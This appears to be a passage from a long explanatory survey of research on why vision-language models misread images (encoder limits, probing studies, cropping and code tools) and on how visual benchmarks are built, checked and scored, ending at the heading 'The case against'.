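In 2024, many multimodal models used CLIP as their image encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs of pictures that CLIP encoded almost identically but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions, encoded differently. The cosine similarity between a pair's encodings had to be above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for DINOv2, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

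The researchers then looked for the visible difference in each pair and wrote questions about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. Their benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that.

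As in *NaturalBench*, a model can score below chance by giving the same answer for both pictures. This might happen because the encoder produced nearly the same vectors for both or because the model ignored the pictures, and we can't tell which from the low scores alone.

Comparing types of question gives better evidence. The researchers sorted the questions into nine patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested how well CLIP could match such pictures to captions. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. This is suggestive at best, because there are only nine patterns and some may be hard for any system. When the researchers gave LLaVA visual tokens from DINOv2, alternating them with CLIP's, it did better on MMVP and still followed instructions well, so CLIP had probably been part of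 the problem.

Two similar vectors can still differ in ways that a language model could use. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues studied three models that use CLIP and found that, despite its known limitations, CLIP gives the language model ready-to-use information about an image's content.

### Reading the answer from the encoder

Researchers can test whether an encoder has captured a detail by trying to get the answer from its output without the language model. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, did this for four encoders, each joined to the same language model. In the matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and another has four, and the question is which of the four corresponds to the first. A program chose the point whose encoder vector was most similar to that of the first point. For depth,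 the researchers trained a small network to estimate distances using the vectors. The table shows the results for DINOv2.

| Task | Guessing | Read from the encoder | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point in two views | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Choose the closer of two objects | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
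| Choose the picture in the same art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

The full model did little better with the picture than with a blank image, and on both matching tasks it did worse with the picture. The visual information still reached the language model, since the same comparison of vectors worked after the projector and in most of the language model's layers. Fu and colleagues then trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model usually helped most.

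However, the comparison favours the direct method, because the program already has the positions of the points, while the full model must find the dots, read their letters and work out what the question means by "corresponds". After training, the language model paid more attention to the dots and letters, so part of what it learned may have been how to read the diagram. These models also used a language model from 2023.

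*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar gap in a newer model. Its benchmark, BedBench, shows objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks from two opposite sides. One task is to count the blocks of each colour, and an answer is correct only if every count is right. People scored 93.3% and the best of 16 models scored 7.2%.

Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.0%. The researchers then trained a probe, a small program, to predict the counts from the image vectors that the language model receives. The probe got all the counts right for 65.0% of the objects, so the encoder had captured enough detail in most cases.

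But the probe had been trained on 800 similar objects and Qwen had not. When the researchers trained Qwen's language model on the same 800 objects, without changing the encoder, its score rose to 68.6%. Some of the original gap may therefore reflect an unfamiliar task rather than a general failure to use images. Even without this training, Qwen did much better when the same blocks appeared as separate flat tiles, scoring 52.4%. When confusing gold with yellow didn't count as an error, it scored 89.8% on the tiles and 6.0% on the solid objects, so it could evidently count coloured squares but not combine two views of a solid object.

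### When a probe finds more than the model uses

The blue banana is a simpler case, since the model only has to name a colour. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten open models on 493 pictures of objects in unexpected colours. For each picture, they measured how much a model's internal activations differed from those for the ordinary version. The difference was about as large when the model favoured the usual colour as when it favoured the colour shown. They conclude that the models encode the blue, but that "yellow" overrides it at a later stage of processing.

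They also report that the final difference in strength between the two colour words predicts whether a model succeeds, but this is nearly true by definition because the stronger word becomes the answer. A more direct test, changing the activations to favour the picture, improved the results by at most 3.8%. Other interventions also suggest that models have visual evidence they don't use. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, raised accuracy in four model families by highlighting the regions that the deeper layers attended to. In *CounterCount*, strengthening attention to the counted parts helped somewhat.

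But a successful probe doesn't prove that the information came from the image. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another, and trained probes to predict the right answer from the model's activations. They then replaced each image with a grey rectangle.

| Direction | Probe | Model, real image | Model, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
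| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe did best on "above or below", where the picture made no difference to the model's answers. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the model's habit of answering "above". That can't be the whole explanation. A model that always answered "above" would score 50% when both answers carry equal weight, but this one scored 70% on the grey images. The names of the objects probably gave away some answers, as they would for a lamp and a floor. A stricter check would be to also run the probe on the grey images.

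"In front or behind" doesn't fit any of the four explanations neatly. The model did worse than chance with the picture and close to chance without it, so it used the picture but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Mirage Probes

*Mirage Probes* looks for signs inside a model that its answer did not depend on the image. Ben-Levi tested two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, by asking them each question with and without its image. An answer given with the image counts as "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer in similar words without it (a similarity score above 0.7), and as "non-mirage-like" if the model responds without the image that it is unsure or can't answer.

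If questions on some topics get one label more often, a probe could learn to recognize the topic instead of the difference between mirage-like and other answers. To prevent this, the study used a language model to reword each question four times. It then paired two versions of the same question about the same picture, one that had led to a mirage-like answer and one that had not.

Simple probes on the models' main activations predicted the label with 57–75% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was highest on radiology questions, at 75% for Ovis and 72% for Qwen. A classifier given only the text of the answers scored 62% and 59% on those questions, so the activations held information beyond the answers' wording. On MMMU-Pro, however, Qwen's probe beat the text classifier by only three points, 57.8% to 54.8%.

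The label is only a rough measure of whether the model used the picture. As in any blind test, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the picture. If a model asks for the missing picture in the blind run but ignores the picture when it has one, its answer still counts as non-mirage-like. The study also leaves out cases where the model invented a picture in the blind run but gave a different answer with the real one, although these are some of the better signs that the picture mattered.

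Another type of probe reached 97%, but it compared the activations with and without the image. The label depends on whether the model, when run without the image, responded that it couldn't answer, so this probe had access to part of what determines the label.

Ben-Levi found no signal in the encoder or the projector. The paired questions could not have produced one there, because those parts process the same picture both times and never receive the question. The result therefore doesn't help locate the cause. Ben-Levi describes the evidence as correlational.

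### Faulty reasoning and missing words

Researchers often classify errors by reading a model's written reasoning. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) attributes about 90% of the mistakes on its visual puzzles to perception or reasoning. The perceptual errors include miscounting and misreading the scene, while the reasoning errors mostly involve choosing the wrong rule or inventing an inference. Researchers examined 44 wrong answers from BedBench this way and found that 42 included a misreading of the picture.

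That can be true even though the probe recovered correct counts from the encoder's output for most objects, because a model can still misread a picture when its language model turns the encoder's vectors into statements such as "three blue blocks". The language model can therefore cause errors in seeing as well as errors in reasoning.

Longer reasoning helps with only some of these errors. On BedBench, it raised the average accuracy of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, at counting the different colours from 49.0% to 59.2%. Their average accuracy at estimating the total number of blocks fell from 37.4% to 19.8% with the longest reasoning. A model can count colours by listing them in text, but if it has misunderstood how the two views fit together, further steps build on the same mistake.

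*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) separates perception errors from reasoning errors by swapping parts of the work between models. It measures how many of a model's errors disappear with stronger perception, supplied as image descriptions, and how many disappear with stronger reasoning. The two groups can overlap, since a better description may make up for weak reasoning. The method also depends on the descriptions including everything relevant, which is hard when the question is about a detail like the edge of a torn scrap.

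There is less evidence that models see things they can't put into words, though BedBench offers some support. After the training described above, Qwen often counted the blocks of every colour correctly but still failed to name the most common colour when asked separately. On objects it had counted correctly, it named the right colour 40.8% of the time from the pictures and 99.4% of the time when given its own counts as text.

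Chen and colleagues proposed a more direct test, using puzzles they adapted so that models could answer by drawing. A model can circle a piece or trace a route instead of describing it. The best image generator solved fewer than a fifth of these puzzles, so drawing does not remove errors in general. But image generators differ from the models that answer in words, so a fair test would have one model answer the same puzzle both ways.

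### Cropping and zooming

Some models can now crop and enlarge parts of an image before answering, an approach that OpenAI's o3 made popular in 2025. This should help most when resizing has removed the detail. Resizing a large screenshot can shrink small letters to less than half their original height. A crop 960 pixels wide from the original file fits within the usual size limits, so the letters keep their full height.

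Sometimes it helps to shrink an image rather than enlarge it. *SemVink* (2025) found that models could recognise content hidden in optical illusions after the picture was made smaller, because fine background detail no longer dominated.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, compared six open models with and without tools on five tests of small details, using the same weights in both conditions. The table shows results for four of the models on three of the tests, including the change from a single look at the image to tool use.

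| Model | V* | VisualProbe | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% → 91.1% | 36.9% → 48.6% | 54.7% → 51.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% → 87.8% | 33.7% → 55.0% | 53.6% → 65.5% |
| Thyme | 80.2% → 83.2% | 43.7% → 46.2% | 48.9% → 55.2% |
| DeepEyes | 83.3% → 83.3% | 42.9% → 42.9% | 54.9% → 54.7% |

Image tools removed some errors, but even Mini-o3, which gained the most from them, missed 45% of the VisualProbe questions. Some of its gain may reflect a low score without tools, since a model trained to use them may do worse than usual when it can't.

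Wang and colleagues then replaced every requested crop with one from elsewhere in the same picture. On V*, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 30.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 87.8% to 23.6% for Mini-o3. Both models often detected that the crop was wrong and kept requesting another until they reached the call limit. Forcing them to answer at that point recovered only part of the lost accuracy. DeepEyes and Thyme scored about the same with the wrong crops as with the right ones, so they gained little or nothing from the crops' content on this test.

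Many crops were also unnecessary. In 64% of Qwen's calls on V*, the model already favoured the right answer over its closest alternative by more than 95 percentage points. Cropping was very useful in the remaining calls, when Qwen was less sure. In those, the correct crop increased that lead by an average of 55 points more than a wrong crop did.

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to request image crops but never gave it any. Each request returned only a short text notice that the image had been skipped.

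| Condition | V* | ChartQA | CharXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single look, no tool training | 80.6% | 86.4% | 22.0% |
| Tools, no tool training | 62.8% | 47.6% | 20.3% |
| Trained with crops | 78.5% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| Trained with text notices instead | 78.0% | 66.2% | 41.9% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a tool call is the text the model writes to specify where to look and what to find. The last two rows of the table differ by only one question on V*. The table also shows that tools can hurt performance, since both trained versions still did worse than a single look on V* and far worse on ChartQA.

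These results are compatible with Qwen's collapse when it received wrong crops. A model that gets no crop still has the original picture, but a wrong crop adds misleading evidence and uses up calls. Shao and colleagues also trained their model to work without crops, and they limit their conclusion to current training data and tests. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) notes that cropping also helps users by showing which region an answer is based on. That holds only if the model used the region.

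### Measuring with code

Other tools let a model write code to measure distances, adjust contrast or draw guide lines. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests leading models with such tools on 161 questions about scientific images, adapted from a benchmark by Handshake AI. Each model answers every question three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right, which is much stricter than pass@3, where one right answer is enough.

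In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, or 103 questions, two more than GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi scored 45% and Astra 63%. Kimi was therefore right in some runs and wrong in others on about 30% of the questions, compared with about 12% for Astra.

Inspecting the image more didn't reliably improve scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol, but scored 60% to GPT-6.1 Sol's 59%. One of the questions shows an image of proteins separated by weight and asks for the weight range of a faint spot labelled 22.

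- GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once, looked at it and correctly answered 40–50 kilodaltons (kDa), finishing in six turns.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It measured the reference marks and calculated a weight of about 48.7 kDa for the spot, which gave the same answer.
- Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, using grids and guide lines, but answered 50–70 kDa. It had apparently measured the printed "22" and its arrow instead of the spot.

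Claude calculated that the printed label was level with about 53 kDa, which explains Grok's answer. Code can replace a vague description of a position with a number, but the model still has to measure the right thing.

### Why a single look and tool use need separate scores

A single-look score measures what a model can get from an image in one pass, at the size it receives. A tool-assisted score also depends on the tools, the limit on calls and the model's skill at choosing where to look. Someone who points a phone at a street sign and wants an immediate answer depends on the single look, while the tool-assisted score is more relevant to a laboratory that can wait several minutes for a measurement.

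Comparing a model's single-look score with its score using image tools also helps explain errors. If a model misreads a serial number in the full photograph but reads it correctly in a crop, the first attempt probably lost detail. If it still fails with a sharp crop, low resolution is an unlikely cause. *VIALS-AA* ran every model with tools, so its scores can't show how much the tools contributed. But a single-look score alone may underrate a model that people normally use with tools, and it is unfair to compare that score with those of people who could zoom in.

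The difference between a model's scores with and without tools can hide errors that the tools introduce. If tools correct 15 answers in 100 and make 8 correct ones wrong, the score rises by only 7 points. Wang and colleagues describe a V* question that Mini-o3 answered correctly at first look but got wrong with tools, after repeatedly cropping irrelevant parts of the picture. Testers should report how many answers changed in each direction, and run each condition several times so that they don't mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the tools.

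## How are the questions and the scoring checked?

A model can lose a point because the question was unclear, the reference answer was wrong or the grader rejected a correct answer. Benchmark makers have to rule out these causes before they can attribute the lost point to the model. Su and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they checked HumanSightBench, which came out in November 2026.

### One question's way into a benchmark

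One question asks which way a little fox is looking "from the observer's viewpoint" and offers five answers: left, right, up, down or toward the observer. The reference answer is left, because the fox's head faces forward but its eyes look to the side. GPT-6 Astra and three other models each answered "toward the observer" on all three attempts.

Candidate questions like this one have to pass five checks, or "gates":

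1. The question must be clear. Su and colleagues drew up a list of common ambiguities, such as whether partly hidden objects count. In the fox question, the phrase "from the observer's viewpoint" rules out the fox's own left.
2. It must have exactly one correct answer.
3. The image must supply all the evidence. Reviewers reject questions that need outside knowledge, and they record which part of the image supports the answer.
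4. Ordinary people must be able to answer it. Three adults who haven't seen any model's answers each get 60 seconds. They may zoom into the original image but not edit it.
5. The text must not give the answer away.

A question is normally kept only if all three reviewers answer it correctly. If one reviewer simply made a mistake, the question can stay after a further independent review. If the reviewers disagree because the question or the evidence is unclear, the researchers revise the question once and discard it if it fails again. By comparison, *NaturalBench* required two people to agree on each answer, and Sheng and colleagues had people validate questions that a live model had answered incorrectly.

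It is unclear how strictly the team applied the time limit. In another of their published examples, the task is to count the rings that have exactly the same colour as a marked one, and the reference answer is 106. Someone counting one by one would have little more than half a second per ring, and under the rules reviewers should flag questions that need "extensive manual counting". Unless the rings form a pattern that speeds up the count, this question should have failed the fourth gate.

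Model screening then left 2,876 questions, on which eight models had pass@3 scores from 24.0% to 65.6%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score overall and on counting, where it solved 36 of the 131 questions (27.5%).

### How much of the gap is built in?

Su and colleagues conclude that models still do substantially worse than people on visual tasks that people find easy. Part of that gap comes from how they chose the questions, because they excluded most that people got wrong and many that models got right. They also based some of the topics on failures they had already seen in models. The 65.6% figure therefore doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra goes wrong on everyday pictures.

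Readers can't work out how large the built-in part is, because Su and colleagues don't report the screening models, the threshold for removing a question or the number removed. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the screening models, for example, that would help explain why it scored 37.2%, below GLM-5.3-Flash at 46.2%.

The eight models tested included no Claude or Gemini model, so the top score of 65.6% may not be the best available in November 2026. Seed-Evolving, a model from ByteDance, where the project was based, came third with 58.4%.

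Human performance is also uncertain, even when all three reviewers answer a question correctly. If only 80% of people can answer a question, it still has a 51% chance (0.8³) of getting past three reviewers, and a fourth person would have a 20% chance of getting it wrong. Measuring how well people do on the finished test requires people who took no part in choosing the questions. Su and colleagues used their reviewers' answers only to select questions, and they report no human score.

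When a benchmark has a human score, that score depends on how the testers combined people's answers. The human score of 93.0% on ChartMuseum is the accuracy of a majority vote among three people. If their errors were independent, three people who were each right 84% of the time would reach the same figure by voting. A model that answers once should therefore be compared with one person, or else its score should also come from a majority vote over several attempts.

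### Wrong labels in existing datasets

Many benchmarks had far fewer checks than HumanSightBench. In *DatBench*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for faulty questions in 33 existing datasets. They ran 27 small models, with roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters each, and flagged the questions that every model got wrong. They then gave GPT-5.2 each flagged question with its image and reference answer, and discarded those it judged ambiguous, wrongly labelled or impossible to answer at the image's resolution.

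| Dataset | Questions | Failed by every model | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME-RealWorld, video monitoring | 2,694 | 1,555 | 1,342 (49.8%) |
| MME-RealWorld, autonomous driving | 5,004 | 2,560 | 2,198 (43.9%) |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 (24.3%) |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 335 (17.2%) |
| ChartQA | 2,500 | 57 | 36 (1.4%) |
| VQA v2 | 214,354 | 2,297 | 1,585 (0.7%) |

The study's headline figure of 42% covers all the spatial questions, which come from the first two rows and one much smaller dataset. Across all subjects, the share was 3%. GPT-5.2 called 92% of the discarded spatial questions ambiguous, 74% wrongly labelled and 50% too low in resolution (a question could have more than one fault). These counts suggest that low resolution was not the main reason for the spatial discards, although Joshi and colleagues say it was.

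Some of the discarded questions were probably sound, because GPT-5.2 was instructed to reject a question when in doubt. A rough check is possible on MMMU-Pro, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 81%, or about 1,400 of the 1,730 questions. Even if it got all 1,310 of the questions that were kept right, it must also have matched the reference answer on about 90 of the 420 discarded ones. Lucky guesses among ten options would account for only about 40 of those.

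The method also misses faults, because nobody checked a question if even one of the 27 models happened to match its wrong label. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how many labels are wrong.

Still, questions that every model fails are worth rechecking. Across the datasets, Joshi and colleagues discarded about 71% of such questions. In HumanSightBench, all eight models in an earlier set failed 461 questions on every attempt, including 62% of the counting questions. Far fewer of these should be faulty, because people had already answered them correctly, but they are the best place to start looking for errors.

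Joshi and colleagues also removed questions that models could answer without the image. These made up 54% of the total and 72% of the general questions, nearly all of which come from VQA v2. As with B-Clean, lucky guesses inflate these figures. They removed a VQA v2 question if any one of the 27 models answered it correctly without the image, so the 72% must include many yes/no questions that do require the image.

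### Telling a hard question from a bad one

A question that every model fails may be hard or broken, and the failures alone can't show which. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) uses human answers to distinguish the two. Its measure, AdvScore, was built for text questions, but the mathematics doesn't depend on text.

It starts from item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate people's skill and the difficulty of questions at the same time. The chance that person or model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

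P(correct) = σ(*γⱼ*(*βᵢ* − *θⱼ*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *β* is skill, *θ* is difficulty and *γ* is discriminability, which measures how strongly the result depends on skill. When skill equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A computer tries many values for all three and keeps the ones that best fit the record of who got which question right.

Suppose skilled people have *β* = 2, skilled models have *β* = 0, and two questions both have *θ* = 1.

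| Question | *γ* | People's chance | Models' chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for models | 2 | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
| Badly written | 0.1 | 52% | 48% | 5 points |

If equal numbers of people and models took the test, both questions would have a success rate of 50%, but skill decides the result on the first and hardly matters on the second. Sung and colleagues give an example of the second kind: "What is a capital of Georgia?", to which both Atlanta and Tbilisi are reasonable answers. Someone who knows both cities still has to guess which one the answer key accepts. "Who founded Tbilisi?" may have just as low a success rate, but people who know more history do better on it.

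AdvScore combines three quantities:

AdvScore = *μ*(1 + *κ*) / (1 + *δ*)

The margin *μ* is the difference in the last column of the table, written as a fraction. The bonus *κ* rewards questions that separate strong from weak participants. Sung and colleagues define it through an integral, which for positive *γ* simplifies to *κ* = 1 − e^(−*γ*). The discount *δ* is meant to penalise questions on which human experts disagree. With *δ* = 0, the first question in the table scores 1.42 and the second 0.05. A score below zero means models do better than people.

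The discount does less than intended. For online workers, Sung and colleagues calculate *δ* from how much the experts' predicted chances vary. On a badly written question with *γ* near zero, every expert's predicted chance is near 50%, so *δ* is also near zero and the penalty is tiny. Such a question still scores low because *μ* is small.

Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to four sets of text questions, using answers from people and ten models. Their own set, AdvQA (unrelated to the image dataset AdVQA), scored 0.31. TrickMe, another set written to fool models, scored 0.13, and its score had fallen sharply from 2020 to 2024 as newer models were added to the comparison. The other two scored −0.07 and −0.21, so they were no longer adversarial. AdvQA's lead is unsurprising because it was the newest set and its writers competed for prizes based on AdvScore.

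The method needs many human answers, including wrong ones. It would be of little use on HumanSightBench's finished questions, because the reviewers got nearly all of them right. Testers would also need the reviewers' answers to the rejected candidate questions, or answers from a new group of people.

Joshi and colleagues use a simpler statistic, because fitting these curves reliably takes results from hundreds of varied models. For each question, they calculate the correlation between getting it right and a model's overall score. A negative correlation means that weaker models did better on the question than stronger ones, which can indicate a wrong label or a misleading shortcut. By keeping the questions with the highest correlations, they cut their document tests to 40% of the questions while retaining about 90% of the tests' power to separate models. The statistic can't be used to assess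 a question that every model fails, because the results don't vary. They therefore reserved up to 20% of the final set for such questions, provided the questions had passed a soundness check by GPT-5.2.

### The same answers, different scores

Even with perfect questions, a score depends on the rule for awarding credit. *NaturalBench* scores answers in groups of four, and group accuracy is the share of groups with all four right. A model that gets 90% of single answers right has a group accuracy of 66% if its errors are independent. It could be as high as 90% if the errors all fall in the same groups, or as low as 60% if each falls in a different group.

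Repeated attempts can raise a model's score when one correct answer is enough. A model with a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass@3, the chance of being right at least once in three attempts, of 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. It has a 35% chance of being right at least twice and a 6% chance of being right all three times.

GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 of 65.6% on HumanSightBench could therefore mean an average accuracy per attempt anywhere from about 22% to 65.6%. It would be 65.6% if the model answered each question consistently, and about 22% if it got each solved question right only once in three tries. In the published examples, the model was consistent on one question, giving the same wrong answer about the fox three times, and inconsistent on another, counting the 106 rings as 56, 78 and 121.

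Pass@3 also rewards guessing. On the fox question, which lists five options, random guessing has a 49% chance of being right at least once in three tries. The rule also holds models to a much lower standard than people, because a question entered the benchmark only if three out of three people could answer it, while a model needs one success in three. This works against the selection effect, so the reported gap would probably be wider if models had to be right every time.

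The gap between models also depends on how the categories are weighted. OCR, charts and shapes make up 71% of HumanSightBench. GPT-6 Astra beats Qwen-3.8-Max by 1.7 points when every question counts equally, but by 4.8 points when each of the seven categories counts equally.

Multiple-choice options can raise scores a lot. When Joshi and colleagues removed the options from AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. Lucky guesses would account for only 7 or 8 points of that 37-point drop, because a model that knew 70% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 77.6%. The options may also help a model eliminate wrong answers or understand what kind of answer is expected. Some of the drop could come from the grader rejecting correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

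Some questions make no sense without their options. For these, Joshi and colleagues reordered the options and gave credit only if the model picked the right one in every arrangement, so a model that always chooses "B" gets no credit.

### One missed fact, no points

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a much harsher rule. Models describe 1,038 detailed images, and a language model checks each description against a list of facts. Each list has about four essential facts, such as the title of a settings screen, and about six details that models often get wrong. If a description misses even one essential fact, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the details it gets right.

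The table also gives the share of images that would pass if errors on essential facts were independent, calculated from the average of 3.9 such facts per image.

| Model | Essential facts right | Expected to pass | Images that passed | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 95.59% | 83.9% | 82.85% | 70.07% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.69% | 84.2% | 84.49% | 69.02% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.21% | 76.0% | 78.23% | 55.23% |
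| GPT-4o | 70.01% | 24.9% | 32.27% | 12.59% |

For the leading models, the drop from the first column of figures to the third, which Wei and colleagues call a "reliability gap", is almost exactly what independent errors would produce. For GPT-4o the drop is smaller than that, because its errors tend to fall in the same images. Wei and colleagues nevertheless take the drop as evidence that models lack consistent perception.

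The strict rule can still be the right one. Someone who uses a model to copy an invoice needs the date, the name and the amount all to be correct, so the 82.85% is more useful to them than the 95.59%. The rule suits descriptions less well because it treats a missing fact the same as a wrong one, and a model may have recognized an object without mentioning it.

The reference facts are another possible source of bias. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-1.8 wrote the descriptions they are based on, and people only verified the result. The researchers discarded any image on which the three models disagreed. This is the opposite of adversarial selection because it removes images that leading models interpret differently. It may also favour models from the same families. Seed and Gemini models took the top four places.

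### When a model grades the answers

Exact matching would reject an open-ended answer of "three" when the reference answer is "3", so most recent benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Su and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the verified answer and told it to ignore any explanation. They did not have people check its decisions, so its error rate is unknown.

A lenient judge inflates scores more under pass@3. If the judge wrongly accepts 3% of wrong answers, a model that is wrong every time will get credit for nearly 9% of the questions, because it has three chances per question to be marked correct by mistake. On questions about exact spelling, a judge might also treat "already" and "ayreadl" as the same, which is the very error these questions test for. A program that compares the characters is safer for these questions.

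Wei and colleagues checked their judge by replacing it with GPT-5.5. Scores changed by about 6%, but the three models in the check kept their order. This is only weak reassurance that the ranking is reliable, because those models were more than 15 points apart. The top four models on the full list are within 1.3 points of each other, and a different judge might well reorder them.

Judges are much less reliable without a reference answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues showed 14 multimodal models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They then repeated the test, adding an explanation that supported each answer. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to invent things.

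| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Short justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary explanations misled the judges as much as arguments written to persuade did. The judges became more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, but their ability to tell the two apart did not clearly change. Their overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two points, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem.

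Such a shift can make a model look much better than it is. At these average rejection rates, a model that gets 60% of its answers right would score about 69% from the judges for bare answers and about 81% for answers with short justifications.

An explanation made the judges more lenient only when it fit the answer. Vague filler text made them slightly stricter, and reasoning copied from a different question made them much stricter. On a separate set of questions about everyday scenes, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, judges rejected 50.3%.

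The judges struggled partly because the questions were hard for them. On average, they could answer only 52% correctly themselves. But even on an easier set, where they could answer 93%, persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers on the main set when they saw explanations.

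Judges rejected more wrong answers on average when told to be conservative or to answer the question themselves first. These instructions didn't help every judge, so a tester would have to try them on the particular model.

HumanSightBench should be much less vulnerable, because its judge has the correct answer and ignores explanations. The finding matters more when there are no reference answers, such as when developers use one model's verdicts to train another.

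### A checklist for judging a benchmark

- Who confirmed the reference answers? Look for the number of people, whether they worked independently, and what happened when they disagreed.
- Did people who had no part in choosing the questions take the finished test? Check their time limit, whether they could zoom in, and whether the score is for individuals or a vote.
- Has a person rechecked the questions that every model fails?
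- What do models score without the image, and what would random guessing score under the same rule?
- Which models helped to choose the questions, and how many questions did they remove? Those models' scores need a separate label.
- How many attempts does a model get, and how many must be right? A pass@3 score should come with the average for a single attempt.
- How many questions lie behind each figure? With 131 questions, the margin of error on a score of 27.5% is nearly 8 points either way.
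- Does the ranking survive a different weighting of the categories?
- Who or what graded the answers? An AI judge should have the reference answer and no explanation, and people should have checked a sample of its verdicts on both right and wrong answers.
- Did every model receive the images at the same size and with the same tools?
- Can outsiders see the questions, the models' answers and the grading instructions?

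## Is a test fair if its questions were chosen because models failed them?

If a benchmark's makers kept questions because models had failed them, its score can be misleading even when the questions are clear, the answers are correct and the grader is reliable. Most research on this problem concerns text, but the arithmetic is the same for images.

### Bad luck and lasting weakness

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It misses about 200. If a benchmark consists of those 200, the model's score is 0% by construction. But if the testers ask the same 200 again, the model will score about 80%, because it missed them by chance the first time.

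Real models also have lasting weaknesses, which a second attempt helps to measure. The table compares three models that all average 80% on the 1,000 questions. The first has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. The second always fails the same 100 questions and has an 89% chance on each of the rest. The third always fails the same 200 and answers the rest correctly.

| | Luck only | Luck and weakness | Weakness only |
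|---|---|---|---|
| Questions missed at the first attempt | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Score when asked those again | 80% | 44% | 0% |
| Questions missed three times in a row | 8 | 101 | 200 |
| Score when asked those again | 80% | 1% | 0% |

If a model's average accuracy is *m* and its chance of answering correctly has variance *V* across questions, its expected score on a second attempt at the questions it missed is *m* − *V*/(1 − *m*). Keeping only questions that the model misses three times in a row removes most of the luck from the selection.

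A looser rule lets in many easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, started from questions that at least one of five models had missed at least once in four attempts. If each of the 20 attempts at a question had an independent 95% chance of success, 64% of questions would qualify. The newest models' 96–98% accuracy on that test may therefore partly reflect questions that were never very hard.

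Rerunning a model can show whether its mistakes were due to chance only if its answers can vary between runs. When Sheng and colleagues reran the model that AdVQA's question writers had tried to fool, it made almost exactly the same mistakes, although a retrained copy avoided some of them.

Requiring several models to miss a question also reduces the role of luck in selection, but it raises the share of selected questions that are broken. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, so every model misses them, and each model independently misses 20% of the others. The broken questions make up 5% of those that one model misses, 20% of those that two models both miss and 56% of those that three models all miss. Human checks therefore matter more as the screening gets stricter.

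Leaderboards have the opposite problem, because the model that comes first on a limited set of tasks has probably been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measures this effect by ranking models on a random half of the tasks and scoring the winner on the other half. Makers of adversarial tests can similarly choose questions based on one set of model attempts and calculate scores from a new set.

### The case against

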